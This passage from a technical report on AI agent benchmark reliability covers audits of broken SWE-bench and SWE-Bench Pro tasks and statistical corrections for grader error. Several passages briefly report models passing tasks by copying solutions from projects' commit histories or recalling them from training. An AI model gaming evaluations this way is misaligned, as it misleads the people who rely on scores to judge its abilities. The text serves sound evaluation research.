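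Some references are correct when a benchmark is released but become wrong later. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They estimated that this lowered one leading open-source agent's score by 28 points. That equals the full share of broken tasks, so the figure is probably best read as the most an agent could lose.

Other environments never worked as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines whether benchmark tools make the changes they're supposed to. In MedAgentBench, which simulates clinical records, the function for writing to a record changes nothing.

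### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The original SWE-bench took its tests from the developers' own fixes, and many of its tasks turned out to be vague or have unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was that 5–10% of those 500 were still faulty.

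Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

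In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave the function another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests covered work that the task didn't describe. A mathematics task described one bug, while its tests came from a change that fixed three. Both kinds of problem produce false fails. The remaining seven had other problems.

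The 59.4% refers only to hard tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That is still above Epoch AI's range, but much closer to it than 59.4% is.

OpenAI's other objection was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Capable agents will fail a test that checks for an unstated detail unless they remember the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, where it had found less contamination.

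In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after about five months and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise both figures.

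OpenAI uses "broken" for all three kinds of error. Overly strict tests cause false fails, and tests that check too little cause false passes. Vague or misleading instructions make the task unfair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

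An independent audit of the full set put the share at 15–24%, but it counted only tasks that are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. Much of the difference from OpenAI's estimates comes from lax tests, which were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to OpenAI's agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to its engineers. Excluding those tasks lowers the two estimates to about 23% and 25%, near the top of the independent range.

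OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. If it solved nine in ten of the sound tasks, it must have passed more than half of the broken ones.

Models can pass broken tasks, so the share of sound tasks is not a ceiling on the score. Lax tests are easier to pass than proper ones. Strict tests reject many correct solutions, but a model may happen to choose the expected name, infer it from the surrounding code, or remember it from training. A model may also find the answer in the materials. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past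 changes to the code. Not every pass on a broken task is a false pass, since a patch that uses the expected name by luck may still be correct.

OpenAI had some interest in discrediting SWE-Bench Pro, because its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on it and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. But the independent audit and the extent of the repairs in the benchmark's October revision both support the main finding.

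### Can models audit benchmarks?

OpenAI's second audit used five engineers for each flagged task, which few benchmark developers could afford. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses a model to inspect a task's instructions, environment, tests and reference answer. A fault counts as major if it makes the task unsolvable. ABA found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% for safety and alignment tasks.

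The best check on ABA used 21 faults in Terminal-Bench 2 for which the maintainers had independently proposed fixes. ABA found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. People also reviewed 56 of its major findings from 12 benchmarks and judged 73% fully correct, or 91% counting partly correct ones. Of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified, 92% were judged fully correct. If 73% of ABA's major findings were correct everywhere, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault that it had correctly identified, and the faults it missed would raise the total.

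ABA's findings also change in its second mode, which adds records of agents' runs. On average, only 53% of the major faults found in this mode also appeared as major without the records. Removing the tasks that ABA flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the faulty tasks had failed correct solutions, but they would also rise if the removed tasks were sound but difficult.

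COBA and BenchGuard are two similar systems. COBA, which *AgentSuite* introduces, combines fixed rules with model review to look for mismatches between the request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than ABA's comparison with the maintainers' fixes, because experts asked to look for the same kinds of fault may overlook the same things COBA does. BenchGuard, from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), is meant to check benchmarks before release. Wang and colleagues compared it with ABA, using the same underlying model, on 24 known faults in a biology benchmark. ABA found 15 and BenchGuard found 13, too small a difference to show which is better.

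An auditor's strictness matters at least as much as its design. For *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a model judge examined 364 coding tasks from another pipeline, which keeps only tasks whose instructions and tests appear to match. The judge found at least one problem in 328 of them (90.1%), though it seems unlikely that so many were unusable.

Checking a model's verdicts with a second model helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude and GPT models largely agreed on which of 2,001 tasks to flag (kappa 0.80). But when two people checked 15 patches the models had labelled as false passes, one confirmed only 10 and the other 12.

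### Percentages of different things

These audits produce percentages that look comparable but have different denominators.

| Reported rate | Share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3% (Dong and colleagues) | failed runs | false fails and broken tasks |
| 38% (Zhu and colleagues) | airline tasks | tasks open to false passes by an agent that does nothing |
| 38% (Gurram) | checkable tasks | references that contradict the request |
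| 59.4% (OpenAI) | tasks that o3 didn't reliably solve | mostly tests that cause false fails |
| about 30% (OpenAI) | all public SWE-Bench Pro tasks | all three kinds of error |
| 25.7% (Wang and colleagues) | tasks in 168 benchmarks | major faults according to a model |

The two 38% figures are unrelated. OpenAI's figures of 59.4% and 30% are not evidence that SWE-Bench Pro is the better benchmark, because only the 30% covers a whole benchmark. The 27.4%, the 34.1% and the independent 15–24% share a denominator, so they can be compared after allowing for their different definitions of a fault.

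An error rate for runs also depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the nine false fails are 9% of all runs, 15% of the 60 successful runs and 20% of the 45 failing verdicts. Dong and colleagues' 15.3% is a share of failing verdicts, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the grader's sensitivity. An error rate for tasks is even less comparable to one for runs, because a task with lax tests produces no false passes if every agent happens to solve it properly.

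### Whether repairs last

Curated versions of benchmarks, which fix or remove faulty tasks, can still contain errors. OpenAI later found 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld runs in Dong and colleagues' audit also came from a curated release, OSWorld-Verified, and 10 of the 57 verdicts were wrong. The results were better for SWE-Gym-Verified, the cleaned set of 1,087 training tasks in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. In a random sample of 79 tasks that the auditing models had cleared, two still had the kind of fault that causes false fails.

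*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows how much one round of repairs can miss. An automated audit flagged 387 of the original 731 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed. The next audit, which compared the instructions with the tests and the reference patch and also examined why agents had failed, flagged 200 tasks. The engineers left 43 of these alone, repaired 68 and discarded 89, leaving 642 tasks in the final version. At most about 30 of the 157 repaired or discarded tasks had never passed the earlier audit, so more than 120 had passed it and still needed repair or removal. Across all rounds, the engineers repaired or removed 66% of the original set. That is about twice the share that OpenAI had called broken, but it includes edits to tasks that nobody had called unusable.

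Sound tasks can also become unreliable over time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the repairs that turned Terminal-Bench 2.0 into version 2.1, notes that a task can change in difficulty after an audit if it relies on a live online service. The paper argues for maintaining benchmarks continuously, like software.

A drawback of continuous maintenance is that each repair changes how the benchmark measures agents. Liu regraded old τ²-bench runs with newer versions of its grader. One release had changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 existing runs reversed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and swapped the order of two models. A well-documented fix to the banking tasks did not turn any pass into a fail, but it moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

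In the telephone-support tasks, the regrading software failed to recognize the format of four older files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software printed them without reporting an error. Liu recommends publishing the grader's version with every score, along with a list of the verdicts that each regrade changes. Since release 2.0.0, τ²-bench has shown its older and newer results on separate pages, with a warning that they are not comparable.

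## Correcting a score when the grader's error rates are known

Repairing a benchmark is slow, and the repaired version may still contain errors. If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall success rate without changing individual verdicts. They can use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

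### From the true rate to the apparent rate

Let p be the share of runs that really succeeded, q the share that the grader passes, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader passes a share Se of the successful runs, and it wrongly passes a share 1 − Sp of the failed ones. Since successful runs make up p of the total and failed runs 1 − p,

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p turns this into a straight line whose slope is Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1):

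q = (1 − Sp) + J·p.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.80. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets an apparent rate of 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 69%. One that succeeds 70% of the time gets 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 61%. The true gap of ten points shrinks to eight, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The gap is always multiplied by J, because the term 1 − Sp is the same for both agents and cancels when the scores are subtracted. The better agent still scores higher as long as J is positive.

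With this grader, scores range from 5% for an agent that never succeeds to 85% for one that never fails. If the best agents on a leaderboard level off around 85%, the grader may therefore be the cause.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel:

(1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp).

Here the errors cancel at a true success rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The grader overstates the success rates of agents below that point and understates those of agents above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its errors cancel at 75%, so it overstates the success rates of most agents.

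### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the equation gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

For the apparent rate of 69%, this is (0.69 − 0.05) ÷ 0.80, which recovers the 80%.

The first equation holds for any grader if every run either succeeded or failed and the grader gives each one a verdict. The τ-bench conversations that ended before the grader ran, which the leaderboard recorded as zeros, break the second condition. Solving for p also requires that J be above zero, since the formula divides by zero at J = 0, and that the labels used to measure Se and Sp be correct. If the annotators overlook the same violations as the judge, the judge's measured specificity will be too high.

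The hardest requirement to meet is that Se and Sp must describe the runs being scored. Researchers usually measure them on a small validation sample and assume that they carry over, but they may not if the scored tasks are harder to judge or if the grader's error rates differ from one agent to another. The validation sample's success rate doesn't have to match that of the scored runs. Se depends only on the successful runs and Sp only on the failed ones, so a sample in which 44% of runs succeeded can in principle be used to correct the score of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

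### A correction with real figures

*MM-ToolSandBox* tests whether agents can read images and act on them with software tools. A judge built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet grades every run. Three experts labelled 100 of the runs, and their majority verdicts compare with the judge's as follows.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 54 | 66 |
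| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The estimated sensitivity is 32/44, or 72.7%, and the estimated specificity is 54/56, or 96.4%. J is therefore about 0.69. No agent, however good, should be expected to score above 73% with this judge.

Claude 4.5 Opus, the best agent on the benchmark's 258 tasks, has a reported success rate of 48.8%. The corrected rate is (0.488 − 0.036) ÷ 0.692, or about 65%. *MM-ToolSandBox* concludes that even the strongest model completes fewer than half of the tasks, but by the experts' standard Opus probably completes more than half.

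*MM-ToolSandBox* warns that its judge is strict and that its scores are best read as lower bounds. By the formula, this holds only down to a true rate of 11.6%, where the judge's errors cancel. Below that rate, the reported score would be too high. The weakest agent, Qwen 3.5-4B, scores exactly 11.6%, so the correction leaves its score unchanged. It raises Opus's score by about 17 points, which widens the gap between them from 37 points to 54.

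Running the judge again wouldn't reveal any of this, because a judge can reject the same good runs every time. When the benchmark's developers had the judge grade the same runs three times, the scores varied by less than two points.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The estimate of 65% rests on 44 successful runs and 56 failed ones, and a few different labels would move it noticeably. Lee and colleagues take over a confidence interval from medical statistics that allows for this. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

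[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] ÷ J²,

where n is the number of scored runs, m₀ the number of failed runs in the validation sample and m₁ the number of successful ones. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the score. The other two come from not knowing Sp and Se exactly. A mistake about specificity matters most for a weak agent, which has many failed runs for the grader to pass, and a mistake about sensitivity matters most for a strong one.

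To get a 95% interval, Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary observations: about two passes and two fails to the scored runs, and one right and one wrong verdict to each half of the validation sample. Without these, a small sample with no errors would suggest that the judge is perfect. They then take 1.96 standard errors on either side, shift the centre slightly, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. In a simulation with 1,000 scored runs and 200 labelled ones, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's errors happened to cancel out. The simulated judge had the same error rates in both samples, so the simulation tests the statistical method but not whether real judges' error rates also match across samples.

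For Opus, the interval is wide, running from 52% to 84%, and its lower end is only a few points above the reported score. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the sensitivity, which was estimated from 44 runs, and most of the rest comes from the benchmark having only 258 tasks. The interval around the raw score is much narrower, at 43% to 55%, but it is an interval for how often the judge passes Opus, with no correction for the judge's mistakes.

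Dividing by J accounts for much of the interval's width. Even if Se and Sp were known exactly, the ±6 points around Opus's raw score would become ±9 after the division. To reach the same precision as with a perfect grader, a benchmark needs four times as many runs when J is 0.5 and 25 times as many when J is 0.2. Dividing by J also magnifies errors in Se and Sp. If the true success rate is 60% and J is 0.2, overestimating the sensitivity by one percentage point lowers the corrected score by about three points.

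Comparing two agents is easier because the term 1 − Sp cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other. The difference between the corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J, so errors in Se and Sp affect it only through J. Both corrected scores depend on the same estimates of Se and Sp, so checking whether their intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the agents differ. If the grader has the same error rates for both agents, the raw scores are enough to tell which one is better, and the correction changes only the size of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.7 points behind Opus before the correction and about one point behind after it, which is still far too little to separate them.

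### How many labels it takes

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled runs bring the interval below ten points in total width. The judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the number of scored runs is unlimited. The judge passes 30% of the runs, which is what it would pass if every run had failed, so the corrected rate is zero. Cutting the interval off at zero removes about half of it. If the same judge passes 50% of the runs, the corrected rate is 33% and 200 labels give an interval about 21 points wide. Narrowing it to ten points takes roughly 900 labels, split equally between successes and failures.

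Splitting the labels unequally between successful and failed runs can reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot sample of about ten successes and ten failures, then using the remaining labels mainly for whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty. For Opus, most of the labels should go to successful runs, whereas the actual sample contained more failures. However, nobody knows which runs succeeded before labelling them, and picking runs that the judge passed distorts the error rates that the labels are meant to estimate.

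Researchers who have human labels could also ignore the judge and estimate the success rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a more precise estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when its verdicts are free and unlimited. If both are 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise than the labels-only estimate when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

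The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* isn't accurate enough for this either, at least for Opus. Labelling 100 of Opus's own runs would estimate its success rate to within about nine points, compared with about 16 for the corrected score. But the benchmark covers 14 model configurations, and labelling 100 runs of each would take 1,400 labels. If the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, the existing 100 labels can correct all 14 scores, so the correction may still be the better choice for a benchmark with many agents.

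### When the corrected score is impossible

A raw score should lie between 1 − Sp and Se. If it doesn't, the corrected rate falls below 0% or above 100%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the error rates are wrong for this agent. Cutting the corrected rate off at 0% or 100% hides this sign that the error rates may be wrong.

*MM-ToolSandBox* contains such a case. It also reports grades from two other models on the same runs and compares both models with the experts' 100 labels. The judge built on Gemini 3.0 Flash has a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 83.9%. The judge built on Qwen 3.5-397B has a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 82.1%. The table shows four agents' scores corrected with each judge's own error rates.

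| Agent | Claude judge: raw → corrected | Gemini judge: raw → corrected | Qwen judge: raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8% → 65% | 53.5% → 55% | 58.5% → 54% |
| KIMI 2.6 | 41.5% → 55% | 50.4% → 50% | 51.1% → 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.7% → 44% | 36.8% → 30% | 36.8% → 25% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6% → 12% | 15.1% → −1% | 21.3% → 5% |

The Gemini judge passes 16.1% of failed runs, so an agent that always fails should score about 16.1%. The observed score of 15.1% is slightly lower, which makes the corrected score −1%, close enough to zero for chance to explain the difference.

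The differences within each row are more worrying, because all three judges graded the same runs and their corrected scores should agree if the error rates are right. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the raw scores are only three points apart, but the corrected scores range from 25% to 44%. On the 100 labelled runs, the Qwen judge passed 17 more than the Claude judge. The two judges nearly agree on Sonnet's 258 runs, so correcting for the large difference measured on the labelled runs pushes their scores apart.

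Chance could account for much of this, since each of Sonnet's corrected scores is uncertain by roughly ±13 points. The judges may also be stricter with some agents than with others, which a single pair of error rates can't capture. In either case, the 65% estimate for Opus depends heavily on the choice of judge, and the other two judges give about 55%. All three estimates for Opus are above 50%, although the intervals for the other two judges would extend below 50%.

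*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to seven judge models, and 30 of the 35 corrected values came out above 1, which is impossible for an accuracy. The researchers had written pairs of answers and planted an error in one of each pair, so they knew which was better. They corrected each judge's accuracy overall and for four kinds of error, but in place of Se and Sp they used the judge's accuracy when the better answer came first and when it came second. For answers that left out an essential condition, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 0.95 to 1.74.

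Chance can't explain this, because for 28 of the 30 values the whole confidence interval is above 1. Li and colleagues attribute it to the four subsets being easier than the full set, where the error rates come from. That probably accounts for the largest values, but it doesn't explain why five of the seven overall accuracies also exceed 1, since those come from the full set too.

A simpler explanation is that the formula didn't apply. It removes a grader's errors from a pass rate, but Li and colleagues had measured accuracy against answers they already knew, so there was no grader error to remove. For a judge that is right 71% of the time in either position, the formula gives (0.71 + 0.71 − 1) ÷ (0.71 + 0.71 − 1), which is 1. It gives the same result for any judge that does better than chance equally in both positions. The actual overall values, from 0.99 to 1.14, are close to 1. Li and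 colleagues sensibly treat the corrected values as unusable. Their study is weak evidence against correcting an agent's pass rate, but the point about easier subsets still applies. A sensitivity measured on hard tasks will overcorrect the scores on easy ones if the grader makes fewer mistakes there.

### Other ways to use the same labels

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in the labelled sample to the raw score, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* sample, the experts passed 44 runs and the judge passed 34, so every agent would gain ten points and Opus would score 59%.

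*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A refined version, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, has the smallest variance any such method can achieve. Both results assume that the labelled runs are a random sample of the same population as the scored runs.

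The *MM-ToolSandBox* labels don't meet that condition for any single agent, because they pool 20 runs from each of five configurations. A strict judge has more good runs to reject when the agent is strong, so adding ten points is probably too little for Opus. It is probably too much for Qwen 3.5-4B, as it would nearly double a score that Rogan–Gladen leaves unchanged. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with their lenient judge. If half of the scored runs succeed but only a quarter of the labelled ones do, prediction-powered inference gives 40% on average, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Prediction-powered inference therefore makes sense when the labels come at random from the agent's own runs, and Rogan–Gladen when one set of labels is used for agents of very different strength.

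Neither method does well with very few labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, point out that the estimated error rates can then drift to implausible values. Their method estimates the agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, confining each error rate to a range that the labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and the estimated failure rate can't fall outside 0 to 1. The method reduced the mean squared error modestly, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all runs alike, which corresponds to a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that first sorts runs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative.

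### Can validity factors be multiplied?

Grading is only one of the places where an evaluation can go wrong. The tasks may be unrepresentative, and a simulated customer may not behave like a real one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes giving each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and multiplying:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

V₁ measures how closely the tasks match the ideal mix of tasks, V₂ how well results with simulated users agree with those from real users, and V₃ how well the graders agree with an independent reference. An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% at the three stages would keep at most 42% of its "valid signal" (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban advises against basing important deployment decisions on a product of 0.50 or less without independent validation, and calls for a redesign at 0.30 or less. Caban describes the bound as a heuristic, not a proved theorem.

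Multiplying the J values of two steps gives the exact overall J when the second step depends only on the result of the first. Suppose a judge reads only a summary of each run, and the summary is sometimes wrong. The summary reports success for 95% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones, so its J is 0.70. The judge passes 90% of the runs whose summary reports success and 10% of the others, whether or not the agent actually succeeded, so its J is 0.80. Overall, the judge passes 86% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, which gives a J of 0.56, or 0.70 × 0.80.

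Even then, the product describes how much the gaps between agents shrink, not what share of a score is valid. Dividing a score by it gives the wrong answer because the division ignores the false passes. In this section's first example, the true rate is 80%, but dividing the 69% score by 0.80 gives 86%.

Caban's three factors measure different kinds of thing, and none of them is a value of J. V₁ is based on a distance between two mixes of tasks, V₂ on the agreement between success rates, and V₃ on a statistic such as kappa. Kappa depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the grader. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* sample, the judge's kappa is 0.71. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 0.33 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, while J would still be 0.69. The benchmark's total validity would then fall by about half only because agents had improved.

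The product isn't a reliable upper bound either. Suppose 30% of runs have a bad task, 20% a bad simulated customer and 25% a bad verdict. If the problems are independent, 42% of runs have none of them. If they tend to occur in the same runs, as they might when a confusing task misleads both the customer and the judge, up to 70% have none. If they never overlap, only 25% have none. Caban states that the bound assumes independence and argues that shared biases would make the true validity lower than the product, but they could also make it higher.

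The published inputs are also unreliable. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a V₁ of 0.62 because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks, but that figure is for the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues report 6% for retail, which would make V₁ 0.94 by the same rule and raise the product of the first two factors from 0.55 to 0.83.

Caban leaves V₃, and therefore the total, blank for all five benchmark configurations. Three of the four benchmarks use a fixed rule, such as a database comparison, so there is no second rater to compare it with. The fourth, WebArena, uses a model judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that judge with human graders. Leaving the cells blank is better than guessing, but measuring sensitivity and specificity doesn't require a second rater of the same kind. Experts could label 100 τ-bench runs, count the good runs that the database check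 fails and the bad runs that it passes, and correct the score the same way as for a model judge.

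## When grading errors differ between agents

A grader with the same error rates for every agent shrinks the measured gap between two agents but doesn't reverse it as long as J is positive. *Differential error* is grading error whose rate depends on which agent produced the run, and it can shrink, widen or reverse the gap. Epidemiologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their work to comparisons between models. It points out that the bias comes from how the errors differ between groups, not from the test's overall accuracy.

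Suppose agent A really succeeds in 60% of its runs and agent B in 65%. B's runs are longer, and the grader misses more of its successes, so its sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B. The specificity is 0.95 for both. The scores are:

A: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 56%

B: 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 47%

B, the better agent, is now about nine points behind. If sensitivity were 0.90 for both agents, B would have scored 60% and led by four points. More runs don't help, because they only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong gap.

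Correcting both scores with A's error rates makes the comparison worse. A's corrected rate is 60%, which is right, but B's is (0.4725 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 49.7%. A's false lead grows from 8.75 points to 10.3. To recover B's true rate of 65%, the correction has to use B's own error rates.

A much smaller difference in sensitivity would also have reversed the order. B falls behind once its sensitivity drops below about 83.5%, 6.5 points lower than A's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates an example in which a new version of a system is actually two points better than the old one, but a judge that is three points less sensitive to the new version's style scores it a quarter of a point lower.

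### Why hiding the agent's name isn't enough

A grader can have different error rates for two agents even when it has no information about which agent it is grading. Suppose it correctly passes 95% of successful short runs and 55% of successful long runs, regardless of which agent produced them. If one in eight of agent A's successful runs is long and five in eight of agent B's are, the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B.

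Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve this either. If the three calls are independent, the sensitivity rises to 99% on short runs and 57% on long ones. That makes 94% for A and 73% for B, so the difference between the agents gets slightly larger. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) explain in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that voting pushes the judge's accuracy on each run further from 50%, so the bias can grow or shrink.

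Run length seems to matter this much for some real judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the set of expert-labelled runs by web agents. The analysis, which they did not rerun, divides the runs into thirds by length.

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% |

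Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents left errors of between −19 and +10 points. Run length may not explain the low sensitivities, because long runs may come from harder tasks and the longest third includes runs that were cut off at a limit. Successes are probably rare in that third, which would make the low sensitivities uncertain.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different task, choosing the better of two runs. Accuracy was fairly stable for records under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for judges that had to read both runs at once.

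Error rates can also carry over well to new runs. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, rechecked its judge on 100 long runs from its own experiments. The judge found all 36 violations that a human expert found, and its specificity was 90.5%. But these rates cover the whole sample, so they don't show that the judge is equally accurate for every agent.

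### The bias of a borrowed correction

Let p, Se and Sp describe the agent being scored, as before, and let Se₀, Sp₀ and J₀ be the values measured on other agents' runs. The corrected rate is then

[ Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) + Sp₀ − 1 ] ÷ J₀.

Subtracting the true rate, written as p·J₀ ÷ J₀, leaves the bias:

bias = [ p(Se − Se₀) + (1 − p)(Sp₀ − Sp) ] ÷ J₀.

For agent B this is 0.65 × (0.70 − 0.90) ÷ 0.85, or −15.3 points, which is the difference between 49.7% and 65%. Ameur and colleagues prove that the corrected rate settles on this wrong value even with unlimited runs and labels. They call this transport bias, because it arises when researchers carry error rates from one set of runs to another. It reverses the order of two agents if the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's by more than the true gap between them.

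Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, uses the same algebra to compare an old version of an agent with a new one. The judged gap has two parts:

judged gap = J(old) × true gap + δ,

δ = p(new) × change in sensitivity + (1 − p(new)) × change in false-pass rate.

The first part is attenuation, the shrinking that uniform errors also cause, and δ is the differential part. Going from A to B, attenuation reduces the true gap of 5 points to 4.25, and δ is 0.65 × (−0.20), or −13 points, for a total of −8.75 points. Correcting with the old version's rates undoes the attenuation but also divides δ by J(old), which gives 5 − 15.3 = −10.3 points. When the true gap is small, there is little attenuation to undo, so the correction mostly magnifies δ.

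Ameur and colleagues tested the correction in a semi-synthetic simulation of four agents. They gave the correction the exact average error rates, so a shortage of labels can't explain its errors. The corrected success rates were off by 17 points on average, and the bias for the worst-affected agent was 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When it used the right error rates for each kind of run, the average error fell to 1.8 points.

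Measuring error rates for each kind of run takes many labels, however. In a second simulation, with 48 kinds of run defined by length, task family and tool use, 600 labels were enough to cover only 21% of the runs being scored, and 4,800 covered only 80%. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried their methods on real agents with live judges.

### Sharing one set of labels between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if it reuses one model's labels for another. The method starts from the labelled model's true success rate and adds λ times the difference between the two models' raw scores. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the raw difference is J times the true difference, so λ must be 1/J for the estimate to be right on average. This gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate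 again. If each model has its own labels, λ can instead shrink towards zero as the judge gets worse.

In Fiedler's simulations, the second model's true score was five points higher than the first's, and the judge's J for the first model was 0.3. When J for the second model was 0.6, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw scores.

Fiedler also used real answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. These are single answers, not agent runs, but the statistics are the same. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points.

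| Subject and judge | J for Gemma / Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | After shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
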